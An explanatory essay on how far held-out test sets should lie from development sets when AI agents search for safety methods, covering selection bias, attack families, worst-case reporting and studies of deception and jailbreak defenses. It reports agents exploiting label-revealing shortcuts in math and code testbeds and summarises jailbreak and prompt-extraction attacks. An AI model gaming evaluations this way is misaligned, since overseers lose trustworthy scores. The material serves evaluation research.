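# How far held-out evaluation sets should lie from development sets

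## How automated search for safety methods is scored

Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on one set of data, the development set, and judge it on a held-out set that played no part in making it. In AI safety research, AI agents now do part of the development. In automated search, an agent proposes ways to make a language model more honest, say, or harder to trick into helping with a crime. It gets a development score for each proposal and uses the scores to propose better ones. After hundreds of rounds, the winner has a high development score, and researchers then have to test it on held-out data. The held-out test can use new questions of the same kind, a different dataset, a kind of attack the search didn't include, or another company's model.

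### The search loop

The best-known recent example of automated search comes from outside safety research. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent had one file to edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then ran what amounted to a small held-out test by applying the 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

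The safety version has more machinery around the same core. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to fix ten failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals). Each agent goes round the following loop for up to 48 hours:

1. It reads a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of everything the team has tried, then writes up one new method.
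2. Once a monitoring model approves the code, the method trains a small target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
3. A separate evaluator runs the trained model on three to five benchmarks and returns the scores.
4. The result goes on the leaderboard, where the best method so far sits at the top.
5. The agent starts again from the updated leaderboard.

A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction of headroom it closes, which is the trained model's improvement over the untrained model divided by the largest improvement possible. If a model refuses 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the headroom. Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall.

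The agents in this study see each method's benchmark scores but never the test questions. Seeing the scores is enough to make those benchmarks a development set, because the agents can use them to decide which methods to pursue. A set is held out only if neither its questions nor its scores are used in the search.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a search tries 16 methods, each with a true success rate of 70%, and scores each one on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent across methods, the best of the 16 scores will be on average 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, or about 78%. The extra 8 points are due to luck, so on a new batch of questions the winner would score about 70%.

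Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general form for one round of selection on fresh questions:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. When the candidates really differ a lot, h² is near 1 and the winner's lead mostly reflects real merit. Late in many searches, the candidates are nearly equal and the test is small, so the winner's lead owes more to luck. Only luck specific to individual candidates distorts the choice, since an easy batch of questions that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

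The formula no longer applies when real loops reuse the same questions across rounds, so Hu and Tang measured the effect directly. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and solving arithmetic problems, kept whichever rewrite scored better on a set of development questions, and checked the final instruction on 600 held-out questions. The final development score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 development questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, also overstated its gains. With 16 questions, the improvement on one task was 38.8 points by GEPA's own score, but the real improvement was 19.2 points.

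More reassuringly, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found that development and held-out scores stayed close while research agents tuned models on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations. They think this is because good machine-learning recipes are short. A fresh agent given a 32-token description of the recipe, and no access to the development data, matched the original agent at 38 of 41 checkpoints, so the recipe can have contained little information specific to that data. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the development examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, the development result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

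Earlier research agents did worse on the real test the longer they ran on Kaggle-style competitions, so they seemed to be overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline when agents reported their own scores on data splits that kept changing. The decline disappeared when an outside program scored every candidate on one fixed, hidden split. They conclude that noisy scoring caused most of the decline and that the agents memorized little.

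These results are consistent given the different sizes of the development sets. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's loops used 16 to 256. Safety benchmarks are usually closer in size to Hu and Tang's sets. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study average about 200 test examples each, and Chen and colleagues warn that their top score, the best of roughly 150 methods, is biased upwards. We should therefore expect some inflation in scores from a safety search, but we can't predict from this evidence how much.

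Choosing among finished methods is another round of selection, and it also uses up data. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods from the leaderboard and picked the one that did best on a held-out benchmark. That made the benchmark a selection set, so they used Petri for the final test. Petri is a tool in which one model improvises conversations to draw out bad behavior in another.

### A worked case: the automated weak-to-strong researcher

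*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, illustrates most of these distinctions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open safety research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The problem and its score come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their procedure has three steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct labels and record its accuracy, the weak performance. They then train a large model on labels that the small model produced, which gives the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they train the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

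PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Because PGR is divided by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, small errors in accuracy become larger errors in PGR. Here, each percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.05.

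Wen and colleagues used two open Qwen models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both are small enough that a training run takes under two hours. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, each in its own sandbox, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store for code. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, each copy got a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents otherwise decided for themselves what to try.

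There were three testbeds, each a yes-or-no judgment. In each, one test split is drawn from the same material as the training data (in-distribution) and another differs from it (out-of-distribution). For chat and math the second split comes from other sources, and for code it holds harder problems from the same one:

| Testbed | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
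| Chat: which reply is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math: is the solution right | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 contests |
| Code: is the program right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents searched for methods on chat only. Wen and colleagues reserved math and code for testing the finished ideas, partly because agents had found shortcuts on both.

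Wen and colleagues also removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server and got back a PGR, with no limit on submissions. The search could therefore use scores on the chat test splits to choose between methods, and Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Although the RM-Bench questions differ from the training data, they belong to the development set, and a high score on them is partly a result of selection.

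### Near and far holdouts

A near holdout differs from the development set only in seeds, samples or small changes of setting. A far holdout comes from an unseen dataset, task type, attack family or model family. A holdout can differ from the development set along at least nine axes, which the table lists roughly from the smallest usual change to the largest.

| Axis | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
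| Seed | The random numbers behind training or sampling | The winning method, retrained three times |
| Sample | Fresh items from the same source | HelpSteer comparisons that the search never scored |
| Scenario | New situations within one benchmark | Unseen text-adventure games, for power seeking (Chen and colleagues) |
| Dataset | Another benchmark for the same failure | SummEdits, for unsupported claims (Chen and colleagues) |
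| Format | Another kind of exchange | An agent using tools, for prompt injection (Chen and colleagues) |
| Attack family | Another technique of attack | A new jailbreak type, after suffixes, role-play and rewording (Chen and colleagues) |
| Model size | A larger or smaller model | Models up to 4.7 times larger (Chen and colleagues) |
| Model family | Another developer, architecture and training data | Claude Sonnet 4, after a search on Qwen (Wen and colleagues) |
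| Task type | Another kind of work | Checking math, after judging chat replies (Wen and colleagues) |

The order is only a rough guide. A new attack family may well be a harder test than a model twice the size. Changes in format and model size can be small or large. For example, rewriting a question as multiple choice is a small change of setting compared with moving from a single prompt to an agent with tools.

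A held-out set can be near the development set on one axis and far from it on another. The hard TACO problems differ from the easy ones in difficulty but share their source, format and task. "Out-of-distribution" covers both that split and the switch from HelpSteer to RM-Bench, which changes the dataset. Burns and colleagues ran an early test that was far on two axes when they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks while refining their methods. Sometimes several axes change together without anyone having planned it. The jailbreak holdout in the study by Chen and colleagues brings in a new attack family, a new dataset and a new way of grading the answers. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model's size and family, the preference data and the training infrastructure. If a method fails such a test, the score alone cannot show which change was responsible.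 Recording what changes on each axis is therefore more useful than calling the whole set near or far.

### The selection gap and the shift gap

Two gaps measure how much a method's score falls outside the development set. The selection gap is the fall from the development score to the near-holdout score, which occurs because the method was chosen for scoring best in development. The shift gap is the further fall from the near holdout to the far holdout, where conditions change. A method with a PGR of 0.90 in development, 0.80 on a near holdout and 0.50 on a far one has a selection gap of 0.10 and a shift gap of 0.30.

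Without the near holdout, the designer of this test would see only a fall of 0.40. The search may have picked a method that scored well by chance, or it may have found a sound method that does not carry over to new conditions. Using more questions and checking the scores less often reduces the first problem, while the second calls for a more varied development set or a more modest claim.

The precedent comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht et al. (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years, and followed the original recipe as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set. They split this drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning on the old test set, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new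 images, and sampling error. The first two correspond to the selection gap and the shift gap.

Recht and colleagues could not tell from any single model whether accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test set because of tuning to the old one or because the new images were harder. They therefore compared many models, reasoning that if tuning were to blame, gains on the old test set would shrink or vanish on the new one. Each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, so they attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. A second random split of the original images, kept hidden from the start, would have directly measured the drop due to tuning, called the adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues knew of no such split, but the designer of a new search can still set one aside.

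Even with both holdouts, the two gaps are estimates, because each score has sampling error and a far set may be easier or harder than the near one. PGR and headroom closed help by measuring a method against a baseline and a ceiling on the same test, but they do not make two different tasks equally difficult.

The designer has to decide how much of each kind of test to include. Fresh HelpSteer comparisons can show quite precisely whether a method found on chat data works on new chat data with this pair of Qwen models, but few people outside the project need to know that. The math testbed helps show whether the method is a general way of learning from a weak teacher, which matters much more. But math is only one other task, and a poor score there might reflect the method, the student model's math ability or how the problems were constructed.

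## What distance gains and what it costs in precision

New items similar to those in the development set are easy to produce, so a near holdout can be large enough to give a precise score, provided that nobody has already scored many methods on it. If a method succeeds on a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For example, if a jailbreak defense refuses 90% of 1,000 fresh prompts that all use attack techniques from the development set, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±2 points.

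Anyone deploying the defense also wants to know how it will do against techniques that were not in the development set. Suppose the designer tries four unseen attack families, with 250 prompts from each, and the defense refuses 92%, 81%, 58% and 89%, for a mean of 80%. Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample size for estimating performance on unseen families is four, even though there are again 1,000 prompts. The same formula would give ±2.5 points, which is too narrow because it treats the prompts as independent.

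### Families as the unit of evidence

For m families with n items each, the variance of the mean score is

variance = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

Here σ² is the variance among items within a family and τ² is the variance among the families' true success rates. The first term reflects which families are in the test, and only adding more families reduces it. The second reflects which items were sampled, and it shrinks as the designer adds items.

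In the invented example, the four refusal rates have a variance of 237 squared points. Sampling error within families accounts for about 6 of that, which leaves τ² at about 231, or a standard deviation of 15 points between families. The standard error of the mean is 7.7 points. With so few families, the multiplier is 3.18, from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96, so the interval is about ±24 points. Unlimited prompts from the same four families would narrow it by only about a third of a point on each side.

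The near holdout therefore gives 90% ± 2 for familiar attacks, and the far holdout gives 80% ± 24 for unfamiliar ones. The second interval is too wide to show that unseen families are harder on average than familiar ones. One unseen family is harder, since its 58% has an interval of only ±6 points, and a near holdout of any size would have missed that.

If families always differed this much, the same 1,000 prompts would give the following intervals:

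| Families | Prompts per family | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | ±137 points |
| 4 | 250 | ±24 points |
| 8 | 125 | ±13 points |
| 20 | 50 | ±8 points |

Matching the near holdout's ±2 points would take more than 220 families.

Real tests show the same effect to varying degrees. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 for Anthropic models when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. Attack families can also differ a great deal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put a guard classifier around an older, weakly aligned model. An attack that evolved its prompts by genetic search got through 3% of the time, while one in which a model rewrote its own prompts got through 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

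Distance sometimes reduces precision very little. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The paper reports training the detector four times, each time without one of four attack families. It caught between 99.9% and 100% of the attacks from the missing family, so the interval across families is under a tenth of a point. However, the four families may share the features that the detector uses to identify them, which would make leaving one out an easier test than it sounds.

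A designer rarely knows τ in advance, and four families are too few to estimate it well. In the invented example, a 95% interval for the spread between families runs from about 9 points to over 50. METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has released a larger collection, with results on 228 tasks in 79 families. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gets its intervals from these data by resampling whole families with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. This method would be of little use with four families, because they allow only 35 different resamples.

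Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in leaderboards that rank AI models on agent tasks. They measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. A model may happen to suit one benchmark, or one scaffold (the software that gives it tools), and more tasks of the same kind won't average that advantage away. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark where rankings depend heavily on the scaffold, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are projections from a statistical model. The argument for breadth also assumes that a new benchmark takes no work to set up, whereas a new attack family can take a lot.

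Adding more items cannot fix some errors in the near holdout. If a single model grades all 1,000 answers and mistakes a certain style of partial compliance for refusal, it will repeat the mistake throughout. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by a language model, calls running more items the field's "reflexive response to evaluation noise" and describes it as futile against errors that do not average out across items. The ±2 points in the example accounts for the choice of prompts but not for this kind of grading bias.

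Comparing two methods takes fewer families than measuring one. Suppose a second invented defense refuses 87%, 72%, 56% and 81% on the same four families. The first defense leads by 5, 9, 2 and 8 points, an average of 6, with an interval across families of ±5. Each defense's own mean is uncertain by more than 20 points, mostly because some families are harder for both defenses, and that part of the uncertainty cancels in the difference. Miller recommends the same pairing question by question. A designer with only a few families can therefore often tell which of two methods is better on unseen attacks, even without a precise estimate of how well either one performs.

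### When a designer picks the families

The ±24-point interval is calculated as if the four families were a random sample from a larger population. In practice, a designer picks them, probably from published attacks with working code. Whether the error should include variation between families depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that adjusting for clustering is appropriate when the population contains clusters that the sample lacks. When the sample includes every cluster of interest, the usual adjustment makes the interval too wide. The interval for the defense's average result is ±2.3 points if the claim covers only these four families, and ±24 if it extends to others.

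*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar ones. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the principle to language models that rate people's writing. Disagreement between the models counts as error if the conclusion is about capable models in general, but some of that disagreement is part of what the study measures if the conclusion is about the particular models in the study.

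Medical statisticians have long had to average trials that nobody sampled at random. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that the population these trials supposedly come from is imaginary. They prefer to justify the calculation by exchangeability, the judgment that the true effects may differ but nothing known beforehand indicates which will be larger. A designer can apply this idea to attack families by asking whether the 58% was predictable. If the defense reads only plain text and only the third family wrote its requests in code, the result was predictable, so the families were not exchangeable and the designer should report the coded attack separately.

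If the families pass that check, the interval gives a plausible range for the average over families like these, assuming that the four are as informative as a random draw. That assumption is doubtful because many published attacks are variations on one another. Four named families may amount to two or three independent ones, which would make the interval too narrow. Attackers also keep whatever works against the defense in use, so later attacks will probably be harder than the published ones, and no calculation on the four scores can allow for that. The interval also runs up to 104%, an impossible refusal rate, because the t distribution is a poor fit for four bounded scores with one far below the rest.

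Higgins and colleagues also warn against reporting the mean alone, because it hides how much the effects vary. For the true effect in a new study they propose a prediction interval:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. In their example of 14 studies comparing how well people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks, the interval for the mean difference was 0.19 to 0.53. The interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, so the next study might find no difference.

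Applied to the jailbreak defense, the formula gives 80% ± 73 points for the next unseen family. The exact width means little because it depends on the choice of degrees of freedom, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* reports that this interval misses its stated coverage when there are few studies. Some other methods achieve the right coverage on average, but that doesn't mean any single published interval contains 95% of future effects. With four families, it is better to print the four refusal rates and say that the rate for a fifth could be almost anywhere.

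### When to report the worst family

People who attack a jailbreak defense can choose their technique. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objected to long tables of attack results because attackers will "choose the most effective attack, not a random attack". Someone who knows that one technique gets past the invented defense 42% of the time has no reason to use the other three. For a claim about security, the headline result should therefore be the defense's 58% success rate against that technique.

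The mean also depends on which families the designer included. For the same defense, it would be 87% without the hardest family and 73% with two more like it. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to evolve rules that insert punctuation into prompts, then tested the resulting defense on 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak. The defense had the best combined score for security and usefulness in 73.4% of the model-attack combinations. The most common response score fell from 10 (full compliance) to 2 (close to refusal). Some severe failures remained, and a user could not tell from either summary figure which attacks caused them.

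*Auto-ART* (2026) covers tests of ten image classifiers against several ways of altering an image's pixels. The average over the types of alteration overstated worst-case robustness by 11.2 points. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) scored 16 image classifiers on 180 attacks, and none beat random guessing in the worst case. A defense's worst score can fall but not rise as attacks are added, so two defenses' worst scores are comparable only if both faced the same attacks. With enough attacks, every defense may fail, and the worst score will no longer separate good defenses from bad ones.

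Even the score on the worst family can make a defense look too safe. Suppose all four families in the invented example disguise the same 250 harmful requests. An attacker who can try each technique in turn needs only one to work. The share of requests that the defense refuses under all four could be from 20% to 58%, depending on whether the techniques succeed on the same requests. If the techniques succeeded independently, it would be 38%. Goodfellow called measuring this share attack bundling and recommended it over using the score on the worst single attack. It assumes that an attacker can make several attempts, which a service may prevent by banning suspicious accounts.

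The problem also arises within families of attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined different settings of PAIR, in which a model keeps rewriting its attack, and of bijection attacks, which teach the target a made-up code. In both, the most successful setting failed on some prompts where other settings succeeded.

For other safety failures, the average can be the right summary. No adversary decides whether a model will next be dishonest in a medical conversation or a legal one, so a designer who knows roughly how often each task comes up can weight the scores by frequency. *Position* (2024) defines both average and worst-case measures for attacks on classifiers and suggests that the worst case may be more realistic where security is critical. The report should include the individual scores either way, so that readers can calculate the mean or the minimum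 themselves.

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to understate that family's true refusal rate, for the same reason that the top score in a search tends to overstate how good the best method is. If the true refusal rate were 80% in all four families, the lowest of the four scores would average about 77%. This hardly matters in the example, where the worst family is 23 points below the next. When the scores are close together, the designer can retest the lowest family on fresh prompts. A family can also score low because its requests are harder, whatever the technique. A test that has to identify the worst family needs more prompts in each one. Twenty families of 50 prompts would give a much better estimate of the mean than four of 250, but a score of 58% on 50 prompts has an interval of ±14 points.

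### A bound on what a shift can cost

The variance formula takes the differences between families as given. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that identifies where such differences can come from. It applies to rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as a filter that decides whether a prompt is a jailbreak. For a filter developed on a source distribution and used on a target distribution,

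target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the filter's error rate on the kind of prompts it was developed on, which a near holdout estimates.

The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that the filters under consideration can detect. Any two of these filters disagree on some fraction of source prompts and some fraction of target prompts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of filters. For example, unusual characters in the target prompts don't increase the divergence if every filter strips them out.

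The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter can achieve on the source and target. It is large when the two distributions require incompatible rules. For example, requests for violent fiction might be labeled harmless in the source data but labeled jailbreaks in the target data. No filter can match both sets of labels, and further search on the source data won't help.

The proof compares the developed filter with that best joint filter:

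1. On target prompts, the developed filter's error is at most the joint filter's error plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on target prompts at most as often as on source prompts, plus half the divergence.
3. On source prompts, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

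Adding these together gives the developed filter's source error, half the divergence, and the joint filter's errors on both distributions, which make up λ.

A designer can use the bound to think about what might go wrong, but will rarely get a useful number from it. Estimating λ requires labeled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. Computing the divergence exactly is intractable even for simple linear classifiers, and estimating it from samples adds an error term that grows with the complexity of the rules.

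Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 word features to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabeled reviews for each type of product. With those figures, the sampling term comes to about 9, although an error rate can never exceed 1. They described their data as "much too small" for meaningful numerical results and left the term out. The distance alone was still well above ½, the error rate of a coin flip, when they moved from book or DVD reviews to clothing. A fine-tuned language model is far more complex than a linear classifier, so its bound would be looser still. A large bound doesn't mean that a method will fail, however, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

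The rough distance they used in place of the exact divergence is more practical. They trained a classifier to tell unlabeled source reviews from target reviews, and took the distance to be greater the more easily it succeeded. This distance correlated well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another. A designer could do the same with prompts from several candidate attack families, to rank them roughly by distance before scoring any method on them. It would still help to check what the classifier relied on, because it might separate two families perfectly by formatting that the defense ignores.

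## Setting the distance from the claim being made

A classifier can rank candidate test sets by how different they look from the development set, but the ranking leaves open how different the test should be. That depends on what people will say about the method if it passes. A company that wants to protect its own customer-service bot needs a narrower test than a researcher who wants to recommend a defense for every chat model. Five steps lead from the claim to the test:

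1. Write the claim in one sentence, naming the method, the failure it reduces, the models and the conditions of use.
2. List what will differ between development and use. The nine axes tabulated earlier make a reasonable checklist.
3. Hold out on those axes. Whatever the claim leaves fixed can stay fixed in the test, which makes a poor score easier to explain.
4. Check that the test still poses the same problem. A model can fail a new test because it misunderstands the format or doesn't know the facts, and no honesty training will fix either.
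5. Check that the test can register a gain. If the untrained model already scores 97%, even a perfect method can add only 3 points.

All five should come before the search, because a designer who has seen the winning method may be tempted to pick a test that it will pass. If the designer has no material for some axis, the designer has to drop that axis from the claim. For example, someone with access to only one model can't test a claim about "chat models" and should name that model instead.

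### Three claims for one method

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a full paper on the ten-failure study described earlier, includes the recipe that worked best against deception. The agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and used three parts of the MASK benchmark as their development set. MASK first asks a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then counts a later answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

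The winning recipe collects the model's answers to neutral questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt adds a bribe, an appeal to authority or a false statement to continue from. Some training examples come in pairs that differ only in whether the planted statement is true. Contradicting everything would get one example in each pair wrong, so the model has to learn to correct the false statements and accept the true ones. The recipe closed 82% of the headroom on the development benchmarks.

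Someone could make at least three claims for it, each broader than the last:

| Claim | What differs between development and use | Held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| This training makes Gemma-2-2B lie less under the kinds of pressure found in MASK | Questions and random seeds | Fresh MASK questions, with the recipe rerun on new seeds |
| This training makes Gemma-2-2B lie less under pressure | Also the topics, the incentives to lie and the form of the conversation | Two or more deception datasets from other groups, at least one with conversations of several turns |
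| This training makes chat models lie less under pressure | Also the size and family of the model | The same datasets, on several model families that the search never used |

The MASK-only claim requires just a near holdout, and a few hundred new questions would test it fairly precisely. That claim would be enough for a team whose product uses Gemma-2-2B in situations much like MASK's, but there can't be many such teams.

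For the claim about Gemma-2-2B under pressure in general, step 4 requires screening a new deception dataset before adopting it. The designer should put each question to the untrained model without the pressure and drop any that it gets wrong, because a wrong answer to such a question under pressure shows ignorance rather than deception.

The claim about chat models takes much more work to support, because the recipe builds its training data from the model's own answers and the designer has to rerun the whole recipe on every new model. Each model family also counts as only one data point for this claim, so testing four could leave an interval as wide as the one for four attack families. Many designers would do better to make the middle claim and name any other models they tried.

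Another axis is what the lies are about. The recipe's planted falsehoods come from five short lists of facts: 16 capitals, 10 chemical symbols, and 8 each of currencies, official languages and continents. An assistant at work might instead lie about whether it ran a test or deleted a file. Nobody could have predicted this particular recipe when writing the list in step 2, although a careful designer might have included lies about the model's own actions anyway. A designer could also add a test after reading the agent's write-up of the winner, as long as they haven't yet looked at any held-out score and the report separates that test from the planned ones.

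### Ten hidden benchmarks at unequal distances

Chen and colleagues had to take steps 3 to 5 for ten failures at once. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks that scored them, and they knew that a hidden one would test generalization, but not which one.

The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks but come from a different distribution, meaning another domain or new scenarios. The mechanism matters because, for example, a model may lie because it is under pressure, as in MASK, or because its instructions tell it to lie, and a fix for one may have no effect on the other. The hidden deception benchmark therefore had to put the model under pressure too.

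They label each change as scenario, domain or format, which correspond to the scenario, dataset and format axes in the earlier table.

| Failure | Development benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Change tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI text-adventure games, InstrumentalEval | Unseen MACHIAVELLI games | Scenario |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Scenario |
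| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a test of stated confidence, AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ | Domain |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits, on whether summaries match their sources | Domain |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, with a new kind of incentive to deceive | Domain |
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench, with false assumptions and pushback over several turns | Domain |
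| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with an unseen jailbreak family and another grader | Domain |
| Reward hacking | Tasks with a revealed scoring rule, tampering with a grading rubric | MACHIAVELLI choices between reward and ethics | Domain |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people and new occupations | Format and domain |
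| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, with an agent using tools | Format and domain |

The distances in this table vary widely, even for MACHIAVELLI, which is the hidden benchmark for both power seeking and reward hacking. It is about as near as a new scenario can be for power seeking, because the agents had already developed their methods on other games from the same collection. It is far for reward hacking, because that development set contained no text adventures.

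The label "domain" also covers a wide range of changes. SciQ mainly changes the subject of the questions, while StrongREJECT changes three things at once. SYCON-Bench adds longer conversations, which could equally count as a change of format.

The held-out sets lie at unequal distances from the development sets because Chen and colleagues split an existing benchmark when they could find no separate one for a failure. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, but these results don't all support equally broad claims. The power-seeking result supports a claim about more games of the same kind, while the prompt-injection result supports one about agents with tools. Readers should therefore compare each result with the claim made for that failure.

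### Keeping the problem the same

The same-mechanism rule makes a failure interpretable. Suppose the deception recipe did well on fresh MASK questions and badly on a dataset in which the system prompt orders the model to lie. The recipe might have learned something superficial about MASK. Or it might work as its designer intended, helping a model keep to its beliefs under pressure, but not affect whether the model obeys an order to lie. Parts of the recipe train the model to keep obeying harmless formatting instructions, and nothing in it teaches the model which instructions to refuse. A hidden test that applies pressure, as MASK does, rules out the second explanation.

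The rule's drawback is that it excludes shifts a deployed model will meet. For example, some operators will tell their chatbot to mislead customers, and a misled customer has no reason to care which mechanism was responsible. In its summary of the study, Anthropic concedes that the failures studied were narrow compared with those in production, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

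The rule also depends on a judgment about what counts as the same mechanism. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the model was showing the target behavior and hadn't just misunderstood the task. This check catches misunderstandings, but two benchmarks can still elicit real reward hacking for different reasons. In the reward-hacking development set, a model exploits a known scoring rule against the user's interests, while in the hidden games it chooses between points and ethical conduct. If the method had failed on the games, its designer could have argued either that the mechanism was the same or that it was different, so the designer needs to write down the argument before seeing the scores.

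An experiment could provide firmer evidence, though few designers will have time to run one on every dataset. One of the human researchers who proposed methods for the study cites a result on Gemma-2-2B, in which copying the model's activations from a neutral prompt into its processing of a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggests that the model still holds its belief and that the pressure suppresses it. If the same operation worked about as well on a candidate benchmark, the designer would have some evidence that the two failures share a cause.

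I would keep the rule for the main test and add a separate test of any other mechanism the claim's wording covers. If the recipe passes the pressure test but fails the instructed-lying test, the results still support the claim "lies less under pressure" but not "is more honest".

#### New datasets and shared shortcuts

Wen and colleagues worried more about the data than about the mechanism. In their weak-to-strong study, agents found patterns in the math and code testbeds that revealed the labels. In math, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In code, the agents worked out how to group solutions by the language model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

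Methods that used such patterns also scored well on the out-of-distribution splits, probably because those splits contained different problems but were built the same way, so they kept the same patterns. For example, a method that picks the most common answer can still score well on harder contest problems if that answer is usually correct. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents develop their methods on several domains and datasets, and that the final test use entirely new ones.

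This recommendation is compatible with the same-mechanism rule, since a new group can build a new dataset about the same failure. DeceptionBench meets both. The unseen MACHIAVELLI games and the GDPR cases meet only the same-mechanism rule, because each was built the same way as part of the development set.

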